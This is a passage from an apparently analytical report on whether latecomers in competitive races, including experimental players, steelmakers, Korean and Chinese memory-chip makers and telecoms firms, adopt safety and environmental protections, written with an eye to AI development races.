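Players in this experiment risked only their own winnings. If their risks had also threatened others, they might have been more reckless, or they might have been more careful, because many people dislike hurting strangers. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

Players also could not copy safety methods. They saw their rival's moves, progress and accumulated risk, but could not use that information to make their own development safer or faster. A trailing player could catch up only by choosing Unsafe. The game therefore could not test the optimistic guess that latecomers inherit safety knowledge with little effort.

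The players were also individuals making quick decisions for a few pounds. A company has staff who can object, a reputation to protect and, in many places, a regulator, but it also has investors who may want it to hurry. It is therefore hard to say whether companies would act more or less safely than the players did. Because everyone in the experiment had a rival, the results cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Some people might have chosen the faster option even without a rival.

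### Whether people who are behind keep trying

Economists have run laboratory races for much longer, usually to study patents. Players pay for research, and the first to reach a target wins a prize. They make no choices about safety, so these experiments don't directly test whether people cut corners. The experiments do show whether people who are behind keep competing, which matters because a laggard that has given up has no reason to take risks to win.

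*Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a well-known theory of patent races and found only limited support for it. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. The race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) assigned the starting positions, which makes it easier to separate the effect of being behind from the player's character. Their 94 participants ran 470 races to 16 points. In each round, a player chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and an effort of 2 cost four times as much as an effort of 1. On average, followers chose an effort of about 0.9, leaders about 1.5 and tied players about 1.7.

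Followers' effort fell sharply as they got further behind. Those two points behind chose the highest effort 61 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent at three points and 31 per cent at four. Those five or more points behind nearly always gave up. The theory that Kassab and Xie were testing predicts that followers give up at two points behind, so participants kept trying for longer than predicted. Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment from *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014), in which stronger competition made laggards invest less and players who were level invest more.

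Kassab and Xie's game included a simple form of copying. If both players invested in a round, each gained an extra point from the other's research, but a player who invested nothing gained nothing from the other's research. This rule implements Cohen and Levinthal's concept of absorptive capacity. After receiving such a point, followers raised their effort by about one level, compared with a third of a level for players who were tied. A follower received the point only by investing in the previous round, so the comparison partly separates followers who were still trying from those who had already stopped, and it doesn't establish that copying keeps laggards in the race.

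### Gambling from behind in sport and finance

Research on tournaments is more relevant to safety because it measures how much risk people take as well as how hard they try. It generally finds that people who are behind take more risk, but mainly when they are close enough to catch up.

The best illustration comes from weightlifting, where athletes must announce the weight they will attempt, which shows how much risk they mean to take. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) analyzed 41,550 observations from major competitions between 1990 and 2006. Athletes took more risk the further they were from first place, but only down to sixth. An athlete in sixth place attempted 1.8 kilograms more than when in the lead, about half of the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The extra risk shrank after sixth place and disappeared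 below seventeenth.

Close competition also affects people who are ahead. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, studied biathlon, in which athletes who ski fast just before they shoot tend to miss more targets. Athletes skied faster, and so took more risk, when rivals were close, whether in front or behind. Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, studied American stock-car racing and counted how many competitors were in a position to overtake each driver in the rankings. Drivers crashed more often when lower-ranked rivals threatened their position, and this threat had a larger effect than the chance to overtake someone above them. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a runner-up who gets close makes the leader less careful.

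If AI developers behave in the same way, a close follower and the leader it threatens are both more likely to take risks than a company that is years behind. *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) describes a two-person laboratory tournament in which risk-taking also depended on how closely the results of the players' gambles were correlated. If both gambles succeed or fail together, a trailing player cannot overtake a leader who gambles too. A latecomer that has copied the leader's technology may be in a similar position.

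*Leading effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* used a natural experiment with professional teams to test whether competitors who are behind gamble in the final stage because they have nothing to lose. Unlike some other evidence, the results did not support this idea.

The finance studies may be more relevant to AI companies than the sports studies, because fund managers take risks with other people's money. Gürtler and colleagues cite several studies in which managers of underperforming funds have a reason to choose riskier investments, since new money goes disproportionately to the best-performing funds. In *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) ran experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Underperforming professionals took more risk when their pay depended on their rank, and also when they merely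 knew they would be ranked. Underperforming students took more risk only when their pay depended on it. People who build AI for a living may also care about their place in the race for its own sake. If so, a game with a £2 prize and players from the general public could understate how they react to falling behind.

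## Steel: new plants, pollution and worker deaths

Steelmakers can endanger their workers and the neighbours who breathe their smoke, whereas the players and athletes in the previous section mostly risked their own money or ranking. Japan, South Korea and China all entered the modern steel industry after the United States and often had newer equipment, so their history helps to show whether newer plants were also cleaner and safer.

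### How the new methods spread

To make steel, a mill removes most of the carbon from molten iron. In the early 1950s, most mills did this in open-hearth furnaces, where a flame passed over a shallow bath of metal for several hours. The basic oxygen furnace, which began commercial operation in Austria in 1952, blows pure oxygen into the iron. The oxygen reacts with the carbon, and the reaction supplies the heat. Invention & Technology's *Basic-Oxygen Steel Making Vessel* puts the new furnace's hourly output at nearly three times that of an open hearth.

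After making steel, mills used to pour it into moulds, let it set into ingots, and then reheat the ingots and roll them into slabs. Continuous casting forms the slab directly by drawing the molten steel through a cooled mould, which saves fuel and metal.

The war had wrecked Japan's steel industry, which made only about half a million tonnes in 1946 but more than 100 million in 1973. Japan therefore built most of its capacity after the oxygen furnace became available. The government arranged for one company to buy the Austrian licence and share it with the others, and the first Japanese oxygen furnace started up in 1957. Japanese steelmakers also signed dozens of agreements for foreign technology, about half of them with Americans, according to Resources' *Steel Is Where You Make It in Japan*. Oxygen furnaces made 55 per cent of Japan's steel in 1965 and 79 per cent in 1970, compared with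 17 and 48 per cent in the United States, according to ASM International, an engineering society.

Japanese steel companies, however, had rebuilt many open hearths in the early 1950s and later had to replace them. *Conversion of Open-Hearth Shops into Basic Oxygen Furnace Shops* (Toyoda, Nakajima and colleagues, 1968) describes how Fuji Steel did so.

Rapid growth did not guarantee modern plants. The Soviet Union was expanding quickly and had made steel with oxygen since 1956, yet it planned to use older open-hearth furnaces for 79 per cent of the capacity it added from 1959 to 1965. The figure comes from a Soviet steel expert's complaint in a trade journal, cited in Tarr's *On the Explanation of the Efficient Diffusion of Technology Across Nations* (1980). Tarr found that central planning and state ownership were generally associated with slower adoption.

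South Korea was an exception. The state-owned company POSCO, founded in 1968, opened its first mill at Pohang in 1973 with Japanese money and technical help. The mill used oxygen furnaces from the start, and POSCO never had open hearths to write off. Lee and Lim found the same stage-skipping in other Korean industries. By 1990, Korea and Japan each cast more than 90 per cent of their steel continuously, while the United States cast about two thirds.

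### The case for keeping old furnaces

American steelmakers had a reputation for being slow. Twenty-one oxygen furnaces were already running when the giant United States Steel built its first two in 1963. In a report to Congress, *New Strategy Required for Aiding Distressed Steel Industry*, the federal audit office (GAO) judged about a quarter of the industry's plant too old to compete efficiently with foreign producers.

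Tarr, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission who was giving a personal view, thought most of the American decisions were sensible. For a company that needed a new furnace, the oxygen furnace was the better buy. But a company with a working open hearth had already paid for it, so replacing it made sense only if lower running costs would cover the price of the new furnace. One study that Tarr cites put the saving at no more than $1.10 a ton on an investment of $18 a ton, a return of at most about 6 per cent a year. When scrap was cheap, the oxygen furnace cost more to run, because the open hearth could use more scrap.

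On this argument, Japan had a larger share of oxygen furnaces mainly because it was growing faster. Tarr therefore divided the growth in oxygen-furnace output by the growth in total steel output, and did the same for continuous casting. The new measure reverses the ranking:

| Measure | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen furnaces' share of steel output, 1965 | 55% | 17% |
| Oxygen furnaces' share of steel output, 1970 | 79% | 48% |
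| Oxygen-furnace growth as a share of total growth, 1956–64 | 61% | 132% |
| Oxygen-furnace growth as a share of total growth, 1964–74 | 100% | 356% |
| Continuous-casting growth as a share of total growth, 1969–74 | 76% | 109% |

The very high American figures are less impressive than they look because the measure favours countries that do a lot of replacement, as Tarr acknowledges. Suppose two countries each replace 20 million tonnes of open-hearth capacity and use only oxygen furnaces to expand. The one that expands by 10 million tonnes scores 300 per cent, while the one that expands by 80 million scores 125 per cent, although both made the same choices. This bias towards replacement is awkward for the argument, since Tarr also holds that replacing a fairly new open hearth was wasteful.

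The distinction between expanding capacity and replacing equipment probably explains much of Japan's early lead in oxygen furnaces. It explains less about continuous casting after 1974, when Tarr's data end. Between 1975 and 1980, the share of Japanese steel that was continuously cast rose from roughly 30 to 60 per cent, although Japan's total output stayed below its peak of the early 1970s, so Japanese companies must have been replacing equipment that still worked. The American share rose from about 9 to 20 per cent. Tarr's own sources found that replacement made more sense for casting than for furnaces, so the charge that American companies were slow looks stronger by the late 1970s.

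The reason for the delay matters less for safety than its effect. A growing latecomer gets the protections built into current equipment sooner, but it also gets any new hazards.

### Dust, and a gas worth keeping

The oxygen furnace gave off large amounts of iron-oxide dust that polluted the surrounding air, according to EBSCO's *Voest Develops the Basic Oxygen Process for Steelmaking*. Dust control was an add-on safety measure, so a company that copied only the steelmaking process would have had the same pollution.

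The Japanese company Yawata made cleaning the gas from oxygen furnaces more attractive by recovering it as fuel. The gas is mostly carbon monoxide, which burns. In the older arrangement, it mixed with air above the furnace and burned off, producing a much larger volume of hot, dusty gas that required expensive equipment to clean. Yawata's OG system, first installed in 1962, keeps most of the air out, so the plant can cool the unburned gas, wash out the dust and store the rest.

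*OG Gas Recovery System and Its Gas Utilization* (Yamaguchi, Takahashi and colleagues, 1978) reports that the OG system recovered at least 60 per cent of the energy in the gas from oxygen furnaces. The extra equipment could pay for itself in half a year. That estimate was made after the 1973 oil shock, so the investment would have looked less attractive when fuel was cheap. In 1977, Japan recovered gas from more than 60 per cent of its oxygen furnaces.

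By 1968, the OG system was one of three waste-gas cleaning designs that, with variations, accounted for most oxygen furnaces in operation or on order worldwide. Yamaguchi and colleagues add that gas recovery was growing in other countries. This evidence shows that the idea spread, but not how many foreign mills licensed the system from Yawata.

Gas recovery falls between a built-in and an add-on measure. A mill can make the same steel without it but then has to buy more fuel, so a latecomer that cares only about profit would often install it. Even so, well over a third of Japan's furnaces may still have lacked it 15 years after the first installation.

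The system gave neighbours cleaner air but moved some of the danger to workers. Carbon monoxide is poisonous and can explode when it mixes with air, so a plant that stores it needs sound pipes, gas detectors and trained staff. Workers depend on the company to maintain these protections, even though they produce no fuel.

### Pollution rules that followed growth

Gas recovery dealt with only one source of pollution. Coke ovens and sintering plants, which bake coal and fuse iron ore for the blast furnace, also pollute. Kitakyushu, Yawata's home city, remained one of Japan's most polluted cities through the 1960s. It became much cleaner after residents campaigned, the city made agreements with companies, and the national government passed strict pollution laws, many of them in 1970. By then Japan was already one of the world's largest steel producers.

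More efficient equipment also helped. Price, Worrell and colleagues found in *Energy Efficiency in the United States Iron and Steel Industry* that energy use per tonne generally fell between 1971 and 1994 in a group of countries including Japan, Korea, China and the United States. Burning less fuel per tonne usually means less pollution per tonne, but a country that makes several times as much steel can still have dirtier air.

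China followed a similar sequence on a much larger scale. Its mills accounted for 92 per cent of the world's growth in steel from blast furnaces and oxygen furnaces between 2001 and 2018, according to Sekiguchi (2021), in *The evolution of non-OECD countries in the twenty-first century*. They added roughly 700 million tonnes to annual output. The government did not launch its ultra-low-emission programme for steel until 2019. For sintering plants, it set a limit of 10 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of waste gas, compared with 50 in the general national standard of 2012. It also lowered the limit for sulphur dioxide from 200 to 35 milligrams and for nitrogen oxides from 300 to 50.

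The government aimed to bring 80 per cent of national capacity up to the new standard by the end of 2025. It used electricity prices and exemptions from production cuts to reward mills that complied. Such incentives give filters some of the financial advantage that gas recovery had from fuel savings. They make a clean mill cheaper to run than a dirty one, but they work only if inspectors can tell which mills are clean.

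Japan and China both imposed their strictest rules after most of their growth, which fits the expectation that latecomers do roughly what local authorities enforce. But limits on waste gas show what mills were allowed to emit, not what they emitted. A proper comparison would need each country's emissions per tonne, measured in the same way at similar stages of growth. The limits alone also cannot separate the effect of being a latecomer from the effect of income, since rich countries tend to demand cleaner air.

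### Worker deaths

Modern furnaces do little to prevent many of the accidents that kill steelworkers. Worldsteel, the industry's international association, counted 74 deaths among its members' workers in 2025 (*Safety and health in the steel industry data report 2026*, 2026). Falls from height killed 14 people, gas or lack of oxygen killed 11, and molten metal killed six. Many fatal accidents happen during maintenance and other irregular work, which mills often give to contractors. Contractors died at a rate of 0.025 deaths per million hours worked, more than twice the rate for employees.

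The overall death rate halved from 0.032 per million hours worked in 2015 to 0.016 in 2024, according to worldsteel's *Safety and health in the steel industry data report 2025* (2025). It rose to 0.018 in 2025. At that rate, someone who works 2,000 hours a year has about a one in 28,000 chance of dying at work in a year.

These figures cannot be used to compare Japan, Korea and China, because worldsteel gives rates only for regions. Some of its Chinese data come through a research institute that does not separate contractors from employees. The deaths reported through that institute fell from 27 in 2016 to four in 2025, but the fall could reflect either safer mills or a change in reporting. The series also starts too late to cover rapid growth in Japan or Korea.

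Other evidence from the growth years is patchy. Work deaths across all Japanese industries peaked in 1961 and fell by about half in the decade after a 1972 safety law, but those figures include construction and mining. In 2007, a ladle of molten steel fell at a mill in China's Liaoning province and killed 32 workers. Investigators found that the mill had used an ordinary crane instead of the type required for carrying molten metal, which was a well-known protection. However, a single disaster is weak evidence of the industry's death rate.

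Korea's recent record shows that experience and modern technology are not enough to prevent worker deaths. At POSCO's Pohang works, machinery killed a subsidiary's worker during repairs in March 2025, and a chemical leak killed a subcontracted worker on 5 November, as Kim (2025) reports in *POSCO reports seventh worker death this year*. On 20 November, two subcontracted cleaners breathed toxic gas, probably carbon monoxide, and a POSCO employee who tried to rescue them also collapsed, according to JOIFF's *Toxic Gas Exposure at Pohang Steel Plant*. POSCO dismissed the head of the works the next day. The Star's *Pohang Steelworks chief dismissed over series of fatal accidents in South Korea* (2025) gave the toll by then as two dead and three unconscious.

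The seven deaths in Kim's headline probably include some at other companies in the POSCO group. The group's construction business alone had five deaths in 2025 (이, 2026, *또또또 사망사고…건설사 CEO, 국감 단골 타깃되나*), and those deaths are not evidence about safety in steelmaking.

The dangers of gas are especially hard to learn from minor accidents. Between 2005 and 2024, worldsteel's members recorded about two non-fatal injuries that kept someone off work for each death from gas or lack of oxygen, compared with about 750 for each death from slips and trips. A mill may therefore have little warning before someone dies from gas, and has to rely on inspections or on what happened elsewhere.

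POSCO has often strengthened its precautions after accidents. It set up a safety task force in 2019 after an explosion at its Gwangyang works. Asia Business Daily's *POSCO to Significantly Expand Safety Management Sites* reports that a worker died there the next year, in a place the company had not been concentrating on. In 2025 the group created another task force and a company specialising in safety. Cohen and Levinthal expected firms with little absorptive capacity to react to failures in this way. In POSCO's case, cost or weak control over contractors' work seems a more likely explanation than ignorance, because the company has made steel for half a century.

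Since 2022, South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act has made executives criminally liable for some deaths at work. Five workers have died at one site of the steelmaker SeAH Besteel since the law took effect, and in September 2026 prosecutors asked a court to jail the company's former chief executive for five years, according to 김 (2026), *중대재해법 이후 ‘5명 사망’… 검찰, 세아베스틸 전 대표에 징역 5년 구형*. Such cases show that the law has not ended fatal accidents, but not whether it has reduced them, because more workers might have died without it.

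The law also sets a high threshold for serious accidents. An accident counts as serious if it kills someone or leaves at least two people needing six months of treatment. In 2026 a transport cart at Pohang crushed a worker, who lost both legs, but the accident apparently did not qualify, as Bizhankook's *Leg-trapping accident occurs involving a contract worker at POSCO Pohang Steelworks* explains.

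POSCO is also no longer a newcomer with new equipment. During pay negotiations in 2026, its union warned that staff shortages and ageing facilities could make accidents more likely (*POSCO workers vote to accept pay deal*, The Korea Times, 2026). A union has reason to stress such risks while bargaining, but the Pohang works has been running since 1973, and the advantage of starting with modern equipment does not last that long unless the company keeps renewing it.

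## Semiconductors: catching up in chips and protecting workers

A steelworks can run for decades, but memory chip makers have to replace much of their equipment every few years. A newcomer therefore gains less from its rivals being stuck with old plants than it would in steel. Latecomers still took the lead in memory chips twice, first Japanese firms around 1980 and then Korean firms in the early 1990s. The Korean firms bought almost all their machines abroad, so their history is a useful test of whether safety knowledge comes with the machines.

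### Developing two generations at once

The contest was mainly over dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. A new generation arrived every three or four years, usually with four times the capacity of the last (16K, 64K, 256K and so on, where K is about a thousand bits).

Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, describes how Japanese companies lagged behind American firms in the 1970s. When they could nearly make the 4K chip, the Americans were already bringing out the 16K. During a joint research programme with their government from 1976 to 1980, the Japanese companies switched to developing the 16K and 64K chips at the same time. They had a 64K chip in 1979, almost as early as the Americans.

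Japanese chipmakers also worked hard on manufacturing. When Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips from six suppliers in 1980, the worst Japanese supplier's chips had one-sixth as many errors as the best American supplier's. The Japanese chips were also cheaper, and most American producers, including Intel, stopped making DRAM.

Between 1973 and 1978, Japanese chip producers spent 17.8 per cent of their sales on plant and equipment, compared with 12 per cent for American ones. Unlike most of their American competitors, which sold only chips, the Japanese companies also made other electronics and could use those profits to keep building chip factories in a slump.

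### How Samsung closed the gap

Samsung decided to enter the DRAM business in February 1983. A Korean public research institute had told the government that a country needed more than 100 million people to support a chip industry, which ruled out Korea.

Samsung began by licensing designs for 64K and 256K chips from the American company Micron and other chip technology from Sharp of Japan, according to Kim (1996), in *The Korean system of innovation and the semiconductor industry*. Song (2000), in *Technological Catching-Up of Korea and Taiwan In the Global Semiconductor Industry*, counts 101 licensing agreements by Korean chip firms between 1983 and 1988, 66 of them with American companies.

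Licensing a chip design was not enough for Hyundai, which had never worked in electronics. When it made chips from a 256K design licensed from a small American company, fewer than 30 per cent of them worked. Hyundai learned the process partly by making 256K chips under contract for Texas Instruments.

Both Korean companies hired people who already had the skills. They opened laboratories in Silicon Valley in 1983 and recruited engineers, many of them Korean, from American firms. Of Samsung's 36 development team leaders in 1989, 14 had worked overseas and another 14 had foreign graduate degrees. Song also traced 28 engineers who had patented inventions for American firms and later for Korean or Taiwanese ones. The patents they cited after moving were more likely than comparable patents to belong to their old employers, which suggests that they brought those employers' knowledge with them.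 The sample is small, but it supports the point about Mistral's founders that a new entrant can gain a good deal of absorptive capacity by hiring.

Samsung ran its Silicon Valley laboratory in parallel with a research institute in Korea, and it developed the 4M and 16M chips (M for about a million bits) at almost the same time. Its teams of engineers might also investigate five possible causes of a fault at once, while other companies checked them one at a time, starting with the most likely.

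Samsung also invested during downturns. Factories make chips on discs of silicon called wafers, and a larger wafer holds more chips. By Shin's figures, equipment for eight-inch wafers cost 1.4 times as much per wafer as equipment for six-inch ones and was 1.8 times as productive. Because Samsung bought early and in a recession, equipment makers gave it discounts that halved the extra cost. They also gave Samsung full technical support because they wanted to show that their new machines worked.

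Between 1987 and 1992, Samsung's chip division put about 40 per cent of its revenue into plant and equipment, twice the industry average. It was also lucky that a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan in effect set a minimum price for DRAM just when the Korean firms badly needed income.

| Chip | Samsung's date | Position relative to the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | November 1983 | About four years behind |
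| 256K | End of 1984 | About two years behind |
| 1M | July 1986 | About one year behind |
| 4M | 1988 or early 1989 | Six months to a year behind |
| 16M | 1991 | First to mass-produce it |
| 64M | 1992 | First to develop it |
| 256M | August 1994 | First working chip |

The gaps for the 256K and 1M chips are approximate and come from a blog post, *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009). ETRI, a Korean research institute that took part in the 4M project, gives conflicting accounts of that chip. It describes the chip as a year late in one place and puts Korea slightly ahead in another (ETRI, 2015). The outcome is less disputed. Samsung became the largest DRAM producer in 1992, and Korea overtook Japan in memory chips as a whole in 1999.

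### China under export controls

The leading Chinese DRAM company, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), began mass production in 2019. It had 10 per cent of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *ChangXin Memory reaches 10% of global DRAM market in Q2* (2026). Its share fell to 9 per cent in the third quarter, but was up from 5 per cent a year earlier. 박 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, reports shares of 38 per cent for Samsung, 29 per cent for SK hynix (the former Hyundai business) and 21 per cent for Micron.

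CXMT gained market share faster than Samsung did, taking seven years to reach a share that took Samsung about nine. Kim puts Samsung's share of the memory-chip market at virtually zero in 1984 and 10.2 per cent in 1993.

CXMT's technology has advanced more slowly than Samsung's did. Samsung was ahead of everyone within a decade. Asia News Network's *Korea's memory fortress under pressure as China advances* reports that Chinese firms mainly use a process two or three generations behind the Korean one. Suppliers competed to sell Samsung their newest machines, but the United States has restricted sales of AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to China since 2022, and the Dutch government has kept the most advanced lithography machines from Chinese buyers. These restrictions probably explain part of the technical gap, though it is hard to say how much, because CXMT also faces stronger competitors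 in Samsung and SK hynix than Samsung faced in the 1980s.

A shortage, rather than a slump, has given CXMT its opening. Demand from AI data centres has pushed DRAM prices so high that buyers care more about getting supplies than negotiating prices. A company with older technology can sell a lot of chips in such a market, but it may struggle more in the next downturn.

### Solvents and miscarriages

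Chip factories print circuits by coating a wafer with a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist and shining light onto it through a pattern. Many photoresists once contained solvents called ethylene glycol ethers. By the early 1980s, animal experiments had linked some of these solvents to reproductive harm, and in 1983 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health published a warning. Samsung entered the DRAM business the same year, so the warning was available to it from the start.

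Researchers from the University of Massachusetts studied chip workers at a Digital Equipment Corporation plant and reported in 1988 that 39 per cent of pregnancies among women in one production area had ended in miscarriage. The figure was 31 per cent in photolithography, where workers handled photoresist, and 18 per cent among women outside the production areas. The two production areas had only 34 pregnancies between them, so their exact percentages are unreliable.

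Two larger studies had industry funding. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, paid for a University of California study of 14 companies. The researchers looked back at about 900 pregnancies and found that 15 per cent of those among women who worked in chip fabrication had ended in miscarriage, compared with 10 per cent among other women at the same companies. IBM paid for a Johns Hopkins University study of 1,150 pregnancies among female employees and the wives of male employees at two plants. Women with the highest potential exposure to glycol ethers had 2.8 times the miscarriage risk of unexposed women.

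The Johns Hopkins study is the most persuasive because the risk rose with exposure, a pattern that is harder to explain by night shifts or stress. The researchers relied on interviews and job histories rather than measuring the solvent in each woman's body, but their results agreed with the animal experiments.

The findings of both large studies became public in late 1992. The trade association urged its members to stop using the solvents, and by the mid-1990s the big American companies had largely replaced them.

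It is much less clear when Korean factories stopped using glycol ethers. *Reproductive Hazards Still Persist in the Microelectronics Industry* (Kim, Kim and Lim, 2015) describes the solvents as phased out but gives no date. In 2017 the journalist Cam Simpson, using confidential Korean data, reported in Bloomberg Businessweek that women in Korean factories had faced potential exposure until at least 2015. If so, the factories were still using the solvents about three decades after the American warning and two decades after the American phase-out. However, Simpson reported potential exposure rather than measured doses, and his report cannot show how many pregnancies the solvents harmed.

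Another solvent had already harmed Korean electronics workers in 1995, when 16 of 25 women who worked with a product containing 2-bromopropane at one company stopped menstruating. The factory had adopted the product to replace a solvent that damaged the ozone layer.

### What Korean health records show

Kim and colleagues used national health insurance claims from 2008 to 2012 to compare about 39,000 women a year at Korea's three largest microelectronics companies with three other groups. The table shows how often the microelectronics workers received treatment relative to those groups.

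| Condition and age | Women without jobs | All employed women | Bank workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscarriage, 20–29 | 1.57 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| Miscarriage, 30–39 | 1.58 | 1.67 | 1.13 |
| Menstrual disorders, 20–29 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.48 |
| Menstrual disorders, 30–39 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.23 |

The differences were all statistically significant, except for miscarriages when compared with bank workers in their thirties. Each year, about 2.2 in every 1,000 microelectronics workers in their twenties were treated for a miscarriage, compared with 1.6 in every 1,000 employed women of that age.

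The miscarriage figures are counted per woman, not per pregnancy, which is a serious weakness. A group with more pregnancies will have more miscarriages even if every pregnancy is equally safe. Kim and colleagues argue that women without jobs probably have more pregnancies than employed women, which would make the true difference larger. This argument is reasonable for the first column, but it does not settle the comparison with bank workers, who also have jobs.

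The results for menstrual disorders avoid this problem, but night shifts could account for some of the difference, since chip workers often work nights and bank workers do not. On the other hand, the insurance data mix office staff with production workers, which probably makes any effect of chemicals look smaller. Kim and colleagues did not measure exposures, so their study is decent evidence that something about the work was still harming women, but not that glycol ethers were the cause.

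### The Samsung illness dispute

Cancer among Samsung's workers received far more public attention than miscarriages did. Hwang Yu-mi, who had cleaned wafers at a Samsung chip plant, died of leukaemia in 2007 at the age of 22. Her father and a group of activists campaigned for 11 years. In 2011 a Seoul court accepted that her illness and a colleague's were work-related, but rejected the claims of three others.

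Korea's compensation agency and courts later recognised cancers and blood diseases in 18 more semiconductor workers as occupational, according to *The relationship between spontaneous abortion and female workers in the semiconductor industry*. Korean courts can infer a connection between work and illness from the circumstances, so these decisions are not scientific proof of what caused each illness. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that missing exposure records should not automatically count against a worker, particularly when the employer had withheld information.

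Samsung and the campaigners agreed in 2018 to accept a mediator's terms. Samsung promised up to 150 million won (about $133,000) per person for a long list of conditions, including leukaemia and other cancers, miscarriages, and some diseases in workers' children. The scheme covered people who had worked for at least a year on its chip or display lines since 1984. Samsung's chief executive apologised for failing to manage health risks properly but did not concede that the factories had caused the illnesses. The mediator chose broad coverage because nobody could prove the cause case by case, so the number of people compensated does not show how many the work made ill.

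Better evidence about causes came the following year from a Korean government agency that had followed about 200,000 current and former employees of six chip companies. It found that the women were 2.3 times as likely to die of leukaemia as employed women in general. The agency thought working conditions had probably contributed but could not identify a particular chemical. Many of the relevant exposures had happened years earlier, when workers handled chemicals by hand, and factories had since automated much of that work.

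### An agreement on greenhouse gases

Chip factories use perfluorinated gases to etch circuits and to clean the chambers used for depositing thin films. According to edie's *Computer chip manufacturers to cut PFC emissions by 10 percent*, the gases warm the climate about 10,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide and last for thousands of years. The harm is shared worldwide, since a factory's neighbours suffer no more from these emissions than people on another continent.

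In 1996 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began a voluntary programme with American chipmakers to reduce PFC emissions. It encouraged other governments to seek similar promises, and its talks with Japan's trade ministry helped bring the issue to the World Semiconductor Council, a group of national industry associations, according to EPA's *PFC Emission Reduction Partnership for the Semiconductor Industry* (2002). In April 1999 the council's members, from the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan, promised to cut these emissions to at least 10 per cent below the 1995 level by the end of 2010. Their companies made more than 90 per cent of the world's semiconductors. China's association joined later.

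According to the EPA, Korea and Taiwan got later base years on the grounds that their companies had used negligible amounts of the gases in 1995. Such low use is a little surprising for Korea, since Samsung was already the world's largest DRAM producer. A later base year usually makes a target easier for a growing industry to meet, because its emissions have had longer to rise.

The members still cut emissions by much more than they had promised. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Industry exceeds emissions targets*, total emissions fell by 32 per cent in a decade when the industry grew a great deal. The associations reported the figures themselves, and companies generally estimated emissions from the gases they bought and the equipment they used. For the next decade, the council aimed to use the best available practices in all its members' new factories.

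### Why the gases came first

Korean chipmakers seem to have protected the world's climate before their own workers, the reverse of what one would expect from a latecomer. They joined the gas agreement at the start while still using, if Bloomberg's report is right, solvents that American companies had given up.

Cost explains part of this, because a company that bought the latest machine got the protection with it. Equipment makers had redesigned their chambers so that a plasma broke down nearly all the cleaning gas before it could escape, and the new method also cleaned faster. Korea imported 97 per cent of its chipmaking equipment in 1989, so it was well placed to benefit. The council's goal also helped. The industry wrote it into the technology roadmap that suppliers used to plan their products, and EPA (2016) expected the goal to shape the market for equipment that cuts emissions. Reducing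 emissions from etching, however, often required companies to add separate equipment to destroy the gas.

The safer solvents were supplied as chemicals, not built into new machines. A factory that changes its photoresist has to adjust and retest its process, and may lose good chips in the meantime. That justifies a delay of a few years but hardly one of twenty, because American companies had already switched and photoresist makers sold alternatives.

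The harm from solvents was also much harder to detect than gas emissions, which a company can roughly estimate from its purchase records. Miscarriages are common in any large workforce, so noticing an increase requires comparing hundreds of pregnancies. Photoresist makers often kept their recipes secret, so a worker might not know what she was handling, and a factory that followed the supplier's instructions could still be using a harmful product. American companies paid for large studies after one alarming result, while Korea had no comparable study of chip workers' pregnancies for another two decades.

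Customers did little in either case, because neither the gas nor the solvent remains in the finished chip. They did act on lead in solder, which the European Union banned from most new electronics in 2006, so suppliers everywhere had to comply or lose the sale.

Pressure to cut emissions of the gases came from governments and competitors. American companies that had promised cuts stood to benefit if their rivals did the same. Korean firms exported about 90 per cent of their chips, so they had good reason to cooperate with a council that also dealt with trade disputes and market access. Workers had no such leverage. Samsung resisted trade unions until 2020, and foreign competitors had little reason to ask which chemicals its photoresist contained.

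## Telecoms: skipping landlines and securing network equipment

A fault in telephone equipment is shipped with the product, unlike the solvents used in a chip factory. It can expose or cut off the calls of millions of people who did not choose the supplier. The evidence about one successful latecomer, the Chinese company Huawei, is unusually detailed because British specialists spent years reading its source code and a government-led board published their findings.

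### Users who leapfrog and producers who leapfrog

People who say that poor countries leapfrogged in telecoms usually mean that phone users there skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones. Sub-Saharan Africa never had more than about two landlines for every 100 people, partly because running cables to scattered homes is expensive. By the late 2010s it had more than 70 mobile subscriptions for every 100 people, although some people had more than one.

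A country that buys a finished network gets only the protections that its suppliers are willing and allowed to include. GSM, the European digital standard that most of the new networks used, encrypted the radio link between phone and mast. But because of export restrictions, some countries received a deliberately weakened version of the encryption, which researchers broke in 1999. A country without landlines also has less to fall back on when its mobile network fails.

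South Korea and China leapfrogged as producers, which took far more skill. In the 1980s a Korean public research institute and four manufacturers developed a digital telephone exchange, the machine that connects calls, and it entered service in 1986. The project to develop CDMA, a digital mobile standard, followed a similar pattern. Lee (2013), in *Capability Failure and Industrial Policy to Move beyond the Middle-Income Trap*, places such projects in the last of three stages. Firms first license foreign technology, then set up their own laboratories and learn through joint development. Finally they move into emerging technologies, with a government that shares the research and helps create the first market. The Korean government helped create a market for CDMA by making it the country's only digital mobile standard, and commercial service began in 1996.

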